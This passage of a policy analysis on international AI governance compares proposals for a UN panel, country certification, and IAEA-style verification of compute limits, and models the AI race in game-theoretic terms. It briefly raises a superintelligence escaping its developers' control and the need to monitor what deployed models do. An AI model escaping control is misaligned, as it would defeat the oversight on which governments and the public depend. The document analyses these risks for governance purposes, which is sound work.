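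Governments have more influence over what the panel may study. They excluded military AI from the start, so the panel treats military chemical and biological misuse as outside its remit. The resolution does not specify how the panel should write its reports or settle disputes, because governments could not agree on detailed rules. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in running the panel, and richer countries refused. In October 2026, eight months after Britain asked for published procedures, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) still criticised the panel as opaque.

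The UN has interests of its own. Staff from several UN agencies served as rapporteurs for the preliminary report. In it, the panel calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, scientists and governments. That may be good advice, but it comes close to recommending a policy, and it favors the organization that houses the panel.

Almost everyone in the negotiations wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the panel. Yet the Council on Foreign Relations found that four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology firms. They may know things about frontier models that outsiders do not, which is useful to a panel with no right to company data, but their employers have a stake in its conclusions. The panel also depends on voluntary donations, which the resolution says must be public. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts'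 of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties are a reason to check the panel's judgments, though they do not show that any finding is wrong.

Some critics think the panel's wording is biased. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the preliminary report defines AI without mentioning the people who build it. The panel does, however, attribute harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. Tucker and colleagues similarly argue that the September brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem with the model. When it announced the brief, the panel called neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson but the agents' goals the graver concern. The dispute is therefore largely about emphasis,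 but emphasis can affect policy. A government that blames the model rather than the company may fund alignment research instead of changing its liability law.

The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel when it reviews the UN's digital agreements in September 2027, four months after the next annual report is due. Governments cannot edit that report, but the people writing it will know that those governments could soon vote on the panel's future.

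## Setting standards and certifying countries

The UN panel can warn governments that safety tests are unreliable, but it cannot make anyone test differently. Changing how tests are done requires standards, which are agreed specifications for how to do something. An international standard changes what a company does only after experts draft it, states adopt it, and each government puts it into national law and pays inspectors to enforce it. A few international bodies also audit how well governments do this and publish the failings so that other countries can respond.

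### Aviation

ICAO, a UN agency with 193 member states, carries out most of these steps for civil aviation. It maintains more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, on subjects from pilot licensing to accident investigation. Technical panels that include industry experts draft them, and a Council of 36 states adopts them. A new standard usually takes about two years from proposal to adoption.

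A state that does not follow a standard can stay in the system. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, it must report how its own rules differ, immediately in general and within 60 days if ICAO has amended the standard. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* explains that this duty does not cover recommended practices. Filing differences lets states adopt strict standards that some of them cannot yet meet, but it works only if governments know where their rules fall short. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, only a little over 60 percent of audited states have an effective system for finding and reporting differences.

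Since 1999 ICAO has therefore also sent auditors. They examine a government's ability to oversee aviation rather than the safety of particular airlines. In the audits of 2022 to 2024 they used a list of 790 questions, covering such things as whether the law gives inspectors access to aircraft and records. The score is a simple percentage:

score = (satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions) × 100

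A country with satisfactory answers to 420 of 600 applicable questions would score 70 percent. Every question has the same weight, so a missing procedure for amending regulations lowers the score as much as a failure to inspect. ICAO calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety.

Across 159 countries, the average score rose from 62.47 percent in 2014 to 68.67 percent in 2024. Governments improved much more at hiring and training than at fixing problems. The score for qualified technical staff rose from 48.5 to 63.2 percent, while the score for resolving known safety issues rose only from 55.1 to 57.1 percent. When auditors returned to a country, the score had risen in 50 cases, by about 21 points on average, and fallen in 39, by about 15 points.

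Anyone can compare countries' scores on ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* website, but ICAO cannot ground an airline. Other countries impose the consequences. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks for itself whether foreign governments meet ICAO standards, and puts those that do in Category 1 and those that do not in Category 2. It downgraded Costa Rica to Category 2 after an assessment in October 2018. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Costa Rican airlines could keep their existing US flights but not add new ones. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists Costa Rica as back in Category 1 by April 2025, with Bangladesh and a group of Eastern Caribbean states in Category 2.

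In its first assessments, the FAA found deficiencies in two-thirds of the aviation authorities it examined. The FAA wrote in the Federal Register (2022) that 90 percent of rated countries met the standards by 2022, and it takes this as broad evidence that the program works. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the FAA drops countries from the list once their airlines have stopped serving the US market, and some of those countries may never have fixed their deficiencies. Still, a country can improve quickly when it wants to. Nigeria raised its ICAO score from 70.12 percent in 2023 to 91.45 percent in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*.

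It is harder to tell whether audits prevent crashes. Fatal accidents have fallen for decades, but ICAO attributes part of the decline to better technology. ICAO reported that fatal accidents fell from 10 in 2024 to 4 in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single crash killed 260 people. An AI regulator concerned mainly with rare catastrophes would have the same difficulty showing that its audits work.

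### Money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has influenced national law without a treaty. The G7 set it up in 1989, and it maintains 40 recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Officials from other countries visit a government, rate its laws against the recommendations, and then judge how well it achieves 11 practical outcomes, such as depriving criminals of their money. FATF publishes the evaluation. It may put a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey list", monitor it more closely and agree on a plan with it to fix them. It puts the worst cases on a "black list" and calls on other countries to take protective measures against them. In October 2025 the countries on the black list were Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

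Many banks run extra checks on customers from grey-listed countries or avoid them, although FATF does not tell banks to stop dealing with these countries. This makes listing costly for the countries concerned. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of a country's GDP. Nigeria was on the list from February 2023 to October 2025.

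Compliance with FATF's recommendations rose from 36 percent of countries in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, according to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). That figure mostly reflects laws and regulations. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, and Trager and colleagues concede that FATF's effect is hard to assess. FATF is therefore good evidence that public lists can get laws passed, but weaker evidence that those laws achieve their purpose.

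### An organization that certifies countries

Trager and colleagues propose applying this approach to AI through an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify countries instead of companies or models. This section calls that jurisdictional certification. The IAIO would cover only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues argue that military AI also needs rules, but that civilian rules shouldn't wait for arms control because it is too slow.

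The IAIO would set minimum standards for national regulation, and governments could choose their own way of meeting them. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, each country would require three kinds of license:

- **Models** trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer would describe the training plan, data and hardware in advance, and the developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. The regulator would also control access to the finished model.
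- **Companies** that train above a compute threshold. They would have to show good security and a record of following the rules.
- **Data centers** with more than, say, 1,000 specialized chips. Operators would account for their chips, refuse to serve unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

National law would add liability for harm. Before certifying a country, the IAIO would check that the country had adopted such rules and could reliably enforce them.

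Members would put pressure on uncertified countries by refusing imports of products whose supply chains include AI from those countries. They could also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to them. The Montreal Protocol likewise restricts trade with non-members. In the stronger version of the plan, a country would have to put these trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. Governments are normally tempted to leave punishing rule-breakers to others because it takes political effort. Under these laws, the restrictions would apply automatically unless a government made the political effort to avoid them. The drawback is that one large market leaving could set off a chain of departures.

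Small countries could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies, though they would still impose the penalties themselves. Countries with leading developers would presumably use their own regulators. This would keep trade secrets away from international staff, which is the main advantage over an inspectorate like the IAEA. Trager and colleagues say the IAIO could be a UN agency, an independent nonprofit or a public-private partnership, and suggest that a small group of countries could begin without the rest.

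Trager and colleagues also argue that World Trade Organization rules would allow the trade restrictions. Those rules permit measures to protect life, health or essential security if the measures are not arbitrary or disguised protectionism, and they favor regulation that follows international standards. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether trade law covers AI.

### One country's certification

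An imaginary country, Aldania, has one company that trains large models, two big data centers and a profitable business exporting translation software. Its parliament passes the licensing laws and sets up a regulator with 15 staff. None of them has evaluated a frontier model, so the government asks the IAIO to do the technical monitoring.

The company applies for a license before its next training run. It submits its plan, evaluators test the model as training proceeds, and the regulator compares the data center's records with the hardware the company declared. None of these checks reveals a problem. Then IAIO auditors, who are reviewing the country as a whole, discover that the other data center rented 3,000 chips to an unlicensed developer. The regulator knew and did nothing. Aldania's laws are adequate, but the auditors conclude that it does not enforce them, so the IAIO withholds certification.

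Members now turn away Aldania's translation software, and their chip suppliers cannot fill Aldania's orders. The exporters, who did nothing wrong, lobby the government, which fines the data center, gives the regulator more money and asks for another audit. Once certified, Aldania has to apply the same restrictions to uncertified countries. A foreign firm then wants to sell accounting software in Aldania, but its programmers wrote part of the code with the help of an open-weight model from an uncertified country. It is unclear whether the software counts as an import of uncertified AI, or how customs officials would find out that the model was used.

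### Markets, tests and supply chains

Aldania gives in because it needs the members' markets more than they need its software. The FAA has a similar advantage over most foreign aviation authorities. But most frontier models come from the United States and China rather than from countries like Aldania, and the United States does not require a license to train them. Under the licensing version of the plan, the United States would fail certification today. Members would then have to give up ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which would probably hurt them more than it hurt the United States. The members would have some leverage if they included Taiwan, which makes advanced chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines that produce them, but both countries depend heavily on American protection. In 2023 Trager and colleagues presumed that the leading AI states had begun to regulate and would probably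 combine licensing with liability, but in the United States, the most important of those states, that has not happened.

They made their plan conditional on international agreement about minimum standards. Part of that agreement seems achievable, because an auditor can check whether a regulator has legal powers and enough staff without knowing how to test a model. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already grades countries in roughly this way. For its top grade on AI agents, a country needs evidence of regulatory action as well as rules on agents, their permissions, human oversight and traceability. A policy specifically about agents is enough for the middle grade. Such a checklist shows whether a government has acted. But even a well-staffed regulator needs a valid test to know whether a model is dangerous, and current tests are unreliable.

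The assumption about supply chains is the weakest. Aviation inspectors know which country's airline has landed, but nobody can reliably tell from a piece of software which AI models were used to write it. Trager and colleagues recognized that software would be hard to control and hoped that export controls would evolve to handle it. The problem has since grown, because programmers now use AI so much that a strict import rule could cover most new software. Open-weight models make import rules even harder to enforce. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights and run them.

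A narrower plan might work, in which a club of countries would require certification only for hosted services and shipments of advanced chips, and exempt ordinary software. Governments can find and block a hosted service with paying customers, and they can control chip shipments much better than they can trace code. The plan would cover commercial providers, but not people who run downloaded models on chips they already own.

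### What exists for AI

No organization certifies countries for AI. What exists is mostly technical standards for companies, with some joint research on testing and an unratified convention.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI that includes both American and Chinese experts. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, sets out how an organization should manage its AI, and private auditors certify companies against it. The auditors check procedures, so a certified company could still release a dangerous model. The standards are voluntary unless a government or customer requires them. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that certification could spare companies from repeating checks in each country, but that the networks through which countries recognize each other's certifiers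 still have to extend their work to AI. European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for writing the detailed standards for the AI Act, and the European Commission cited the missing standards as a reason to postpone the duties for high-risk systems.

National AI safety and security institutes, which are government teams that evaluate advanced models, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members have jointly tested models in several languages and, in 2025, AI agents, mainly to learn how to get comparable results. They do not issue certificates, and no country has to act on their findings. China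 was not among the founders, so the network cannot settle which tests both China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, would accept.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join. The convention would bind its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI, but would give them much more choice over how to deal with private companies. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. In August 2026 Magliveras, a professor of international law, wrote that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it.

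### Why tests age

ICAO's two-year process for setting standards would be too slow for AI tests. If a standards body had proposed the FrontierMath test as a measure of dangerous ability in January 2025, models would have solved most of its problems before the standard took effect. A test designed for chatbots may also fail to measure what agents do with tools.

A related problem with compute thresholds is that if a new algorithm cuts the compute needed for a given ability to a tenth, a model can fall below the threshold without being any less capable. To correct for this, standard-setters have to know about the algorithm, which its inventors would rather keep secret. Trager and colleagues suggest that a regulator could partly get around this by using each model's compute use and performance to estimate the gain in efficiency without seeing the algorithm.

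*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) proposes building certificates around governance criteria that stay useful for longer, such as ethics training for developers, and adjusting the technical criteria as AI changes. Developers' training will still matter in five years, unlike most benchmarks, but it is weak evidence of what a particular model can do. A certificate probably needs both kinds of criteria, with a much faster procedure for revising the technical ones.

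### Technical and ethical standards

Rival governments find it easier to agree on how to measure something than on what is fair. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, points out that narrow technical aims are easier to monitor and enforce because people can turn them into software tools and metrics. Broad aims such as social cohesion are vague and politically contested. Companies also gain from common technical specifications, since they can sell one product in many countries. Governments that disagree about privacy or free speech may still all want to prevent an AI-assisted attack on a power grid.

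The line between the two is not always clear. Engineers can measure whether a hiring system rejects more women than men, but someone has to decide which groups to compare and how large a gap is acceptable. Schiff also warns that a narrow technical agenda can leave out harms that do not come from any single system, such as growing inequality between countries.

Secrecy can make standards harder to set where governments agree than where they disagree. Trager and colleagues expect that an international body could develop many tests for bias without learning anything sensitive, even though governments disagree about fairness. For the most dangerous capabilities, governments may agree on the aim but be unable to share a test, because a good one could reveal how to carry out an attack or how a leading developer built its model. The IAEA has handled a similar problem by letting a few trusted staff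 see national intelligence under strict confidentiality. An AI body could do the same, or accept a recommended standard without the technical explanation behind it, though a government is less likely to adopt a rule when a rival will not say why it is needed.

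## Monitoring and verifying limits on AI development

Under the certification plan, each government would police its own companies, and outsiders would check how well it did so. Rival countries are unlikely to accept that for a limit on AI development itself, because a country that secretly broke the limit could pull ahead of those that kept it. They would want verification, which means gathering and checking evidence that a party is keeping an agreement. The usual model is the IAEA, whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA calls this work safeguards.

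### How nuclear safeguards work

A state under full safeguards starts by sending the IAEA a declaration that gives the design of each nuclear facility and the type, quantity, form and location of the nuclear material inside. For a new facility, the state sends the design before any nuclear material arrives.

The operator then keeps accounts of the material, much as a shop keeps track of its stock. At the end of each period, inspectors compare what should be there with what is there:

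material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

At a plant that handles powders or liquids, the result is rarely zero, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to the equipment. Inspectors have to judge whether the gap is too large to be a measurement error.

Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has opened a container or moved something. During a visit, inspectors count items, measure some of them, send samples to laboratories and check the seals. They cannot measure everything, so they decide in advance what chance they want of finding a problem. For fresh fuel, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, they might count the items and test enough of them for a 50 percent chance of finding a gross defect.

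About once a year, IAEA analysts evaluate the state as a whole. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how they compare what the state reports, what inspectors find, and information from other sources, including news reports, scientific papers and other governments. The analysts also map the technically plausible routes to a bomb, without judging whether the government wants one. The IAEA then draws a conclusion. The strongest, called the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities.

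To plan inspections, the IAEA needs to know how much missing nuclear material matters and how soon inspectors must notice the loss. It defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". Its deadlines for detection depend on conversion time, an estimate of how long a well-prepared state would take to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb.

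| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unused compounds such as oxides | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in spent fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

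The IAEA now adjusts its inspection schedule to each state. Its traditional goals were a compromise, because a state could finish converting metal three weeks before inspectors found it missing in a monthly check.

### The secret program in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found no sign that any had been diverted. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq, and they discovered a large undeclared program to enrich uranium. Some of the research had taken place at Tuwaitha, a complex near Baghdad that inspectors had visited for years.

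The inspectors' accounts could be correct and still miss this program, because Iraq had never declared it. The IAEA had the right to request special inspections elsewhere in a country but had never done so to look for a secret site. In 1993 it began Programme 93+2, a review of ways to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. It could take some of the proposed measures under its existing powers. Others needed new legal authority, which led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997.

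A state that accepts the protocol reports on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. It also lets inspectors visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples to look for traces of undeclared work. The protocol is voluntary, and the IAEA draws its broader conclusion only for states that have accepted it. An AI inspectorate would face the same problem as the inspectors in Iraq if it monitored only the data centers that governments told it about.

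### What AI inspectors would count

Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or enriched uranium, so the IAEA can concentrate on those materials. The main ingredients of AI are algorithms, data and compute. Most proposals for an AI inspectorate concentrate on compute because people can copy algorithms, data and finished models quickly and at almost no cost, but cannot copy chips.

Still, a chip can do permitted work one day and forbidden work the next, so inspectors who count chips learn only what a data center could do. The nearest counterpart of a significant quantity is an amount of computing, which depends on time as well as hardware:

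training compute (FLOP) = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a developer might use 40 percent of that capacity. Ten thousand of these chips would perform 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second. They would reach the limit after 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days. With 100,000 chips, the same run would take about 29 days.

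Yearly inspections could therefore miss the faster run, and even monthly ones might, so a large data center needs continuous monitoring. The slower run gives inspectors and whistleblowers ten months to notice it, but it uses a tenth of the chips and about a tenth of the power, so the building is harder to spot. With 1,000 chips the run would take almost eight years, and the model would probably be obsolete before it was finished. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on big sites if the limit is as high as 10²⁶ FLOP, but not if it is 10²⁴, which 1,000 chips would reach in 29 days.

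Inspectors may not know what share of a data center's capacity a developer uses or how precisely its chips calculate, and chips run faster at lower precision. By assuming the fastest possible use, inspectors can set an upper limit on what the data center could have trained.

A harder problem is that the amount of compute needed to train a dangerous model keeps shrinking, while eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as they are now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. On that trend, a developer who needed 290 days to train a model this year could train an equally capable one on the same chips in 97 days next year, and in 32 days the year after. A treaty would need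 some way to lower its thresholds, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites.

### An "IAEA for AI"

The best-known call for such an inspectorate is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of the company's founders. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. An international authority would oversee projects above some threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test them against safety standards and restrict their deployment. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then implement it. Smaller models would be exempt, and governments would decide what an AI may say. The proposal gives no figure for the threshold and does not explain why rival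 governments would admit inspectors.

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" ask for more than the IAEA does. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, describes inspectors who would know where the biggest data centers are, check that no chips go missing and that nobody smuggles out model weights, and audit AI systems against safety and security standards. Counting chips resembles counting uranium, but auditing a model requires testing what it can do, and current tests are unreliable.

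The IAEA is also a limited model because it does not apply full safeguards to the most powerful states. It checks only selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the treaty, including the United States and China, and NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that these states may withdraw material from safeguards under their agreements. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the United States and China, so arms control between Washington and Moscow is a closer precedent. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of certain missile factories for 13 years and weigh or sometimes x-ray large vehicles as they left, but they could not go inside the factories. Watching the gates of a data center would achieve much less, because a model can be removed without a vehicle.

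Krawec does not argue for or against an IAEA for AI, and asks instead which of the IAEA's tools would be useful. The review covers 24 of them. For each one, Krawec looks for an equivalent that would apply to compute or to model development, and considers how hard it would be technically, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could start. Three examples show the range:

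- High feasibility: a database of public information. The IAEA's own system collects news, papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission.
- Medium feasibility: voluntary reporting. AI companies already publish documents about their models' abilities and risks, and could add incidents, audits and the compute they used.
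- Low feasibility: inventory lists. Data centers would confidentially report all their chips, servers and networking equipment, but no international body has the power to make them do so.

The tools that are easiest to copy provide the weakest evidence, since a developer hiding a training run would be unlikely to report it. An inventory list would be far more useful and is technically simple, so the main obstacle is political. Krawec also emphasizes that the IAEA is confident in its findings largely because it compares its three streams of information. A public database would therefore be more useful if inspectors could compare it with their own findings. In the meantime, Krawec recommends an international research program on verification, perhaps within the OECD.

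### A draft agreement

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that goes much further than OpenAI's proposal. They argue that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, possibly for decades. OpenAI's founders wrote in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

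The United States and China would lead the coalition, and either could veto its decisions. Its members would accept these limits:

- No training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.
- No further training above 10²³ FLOP for models that already exist.
- No clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s outside declared facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
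- No research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify, such as new ways to train a model across many small sites.

People could keep using existing models, and the coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. But the limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used about three times the maximum.

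Each country would have 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of their chips, with locations and serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until the coalition certified their destruction. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center.

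Before a run in the monitored range, the developer would have to show its code and training data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing. Afterward they could check the run using cameras and measurements of power and network traffic, or repeat some of the declared work and compare the results. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already runs more than 1,400 cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

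The 16-chip rule fits the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at low precision and half their capacity, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore easily pass the lower threshold, but reaching the upper one would be impractical.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, put trade secrets at risk, and create surveillance powers that governments could abuse. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist, and they expect the 16-chip rule to be hard to enforce. Finding a data center with 100,000 chips is easy, and finding one with 10,000 probably is too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think it may become quite difficult below 100. Military and intelligence data centers might get less intrusive inspections,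 which other members could consider unfair.

The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, it was not obvious to Scher and colleagues that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence just by running. That assumption is much weaker now, since a year later Claude was leading part of Anthropic's research under human supervision. Inspectors would now also have to check what finished models are doing, and Scher and colleagues do not know how difficult that would be.

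### What inspectors could verify now

The simplest methods for monitoring declared data centers are ready to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms and finds that inspectors could begin site visits using existing technology. Cloud companies already keep records of who rents which chips and for how long, and power meters give a rough idea of how heavily a data center is being used. Software has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy from data on power, network traffic and chip activity. However, the operators in that case were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator trying to fool it.

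The methods that would reveal the most about what a chip is doing need years of development. Meters built into chips could count operations, but chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and the meters would then take about four more years to become common enough. In proof of training, another proposed method, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, and inspectors repeat parts of the run to check that each copy leads to the next. Researchers have not yet made this both secure and efficient. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, as raw evidence for later checks. It does not address undeclared chips.

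People may at first be more useful than technology for verifying limits on AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check the use of thousands of chips over several months. Three are technical and rely on security features in chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think these human methods could give some assurance with little preparation, while operators could probably get around the technical ones until research improves them. But it is hard to say how well the human methods would work. A whistleblower program, for example, depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

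Hidden data centers are a bigger problem for verification than known ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that they focus more on controlling known facilities than on finding unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect verification to fail first at finding hidden sites. Satellites can usually find a data center that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, because it needs unusually large cooling equipment. Smaller ones look more like ordinary commercial buildings. In one test, a program that classified satellite images identified every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

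Sales records help too. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody can rule out a facility equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner makes a serious effort to hide it. By the earlier calculation, even 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year. With today's methods, a treaty could be fairly effective against companies that train models in large, known data centers, but it would offer much less assurance against a secret government project.

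### Software is not uranium

Many critics reject the comparison with the IAEA because software, unlike uranium, gives off no radiation and is easy to copy. Defenders reply that chips and data centers are physical, and that very few companies can make the most advanced chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts the share of TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, at about 90 percent. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore track new chips from a small number of factories.

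This answer works well for large new training runs, at least while chip production remains so concentrated, though China is already building its own supply chain. It works less well for finished models, especially open-weight ones, because running a model takes much less hardware than training it. It will also become weaker if developers can train large models without putting all the chips in one place. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections.

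Inspection can be politically unacceptable even when there is physical hardware to inspect. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) finds workable ways to verify some agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons.

The reply is weakest for limits on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of these innovations took less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But researchers often need larger experiments to learn whether an idea still works at scale, and inspectors would be more likely to notice those.

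Inspectors would have to verify the rest by watching people. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance frontier AI, and lists 28 ways to check on them and their employers, including interviews, resident auditors and automatic review of code. Some methods, such as rewarding whistleblowers, have encouraging precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Others, such as short-notice inspections, have seen little use. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand one at any facility in another member state, but none has ever done so.

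Watching researchers will also reveal less as AI does more of the research. Governments could monitor AI systems more closely than they monitor people without raising the same legal and moral objections. But they would first have to find the systems, which could be difficult because a small model can run on an ordinary computer.

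## Why states join, comply or leave

Governments join an agreement and comply with it when they expect to be better off inside it than outside. Even good inspectors cannot make them do either. Much of the dispute over AI treaties is about whether the leading states would be better off inside one.

### Two kinds of race

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It offers two common ways to describe an AI race between two states. In this table, a higher number is a better result for the state making the choice.

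| Choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain (either game) | 10 | 0 |
| Race (assurance game) | 2 | 1 |
| Race (prisoner's dilemma) | 12 | 1 |

In an assurance game, a state does best by copying its rival. Restraint gives it a payoff of 10 rather than 2 if the rival also shows restraint, and racing gives it 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both states race and each gets 1, although each would get 10 if both showed restraint.

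The assurance payoffs come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024), which calls the game a trust dilemma. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The prisoner's dilemma differs only in the payoff for racing while the rival holds back. Showing that AI is a prisoner's dilemma would therefore require showing that the United States, for example, would gain by racing even if China had verifiably stopped.

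Critics of a pause often make the weaker claim that a state should not stop alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, that a unilateral moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That may be true, but stopping alone is a mistake in both games, so the warning is not evidence for one over the other.

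Katzke and Futerman assume, as supporters of a race to superintelligence usually do, that the first state to have it would dominate every other military. Rivals would then have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat foreign armies would also threaten its own country if it escaped control, and the few people in charge of it could use it to overthrow their government. Winning the race would therefore be worth much less than it seems. The argument has little force against someone who expects AI to bring gradual economic and military gains. Katzke and Futerman themselves think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

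They also explain why a government that fully understands the danger might still race. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will go ahead. But if an agreement with good verification cut the chance of China building one to 5 percent, they would do better to stop.

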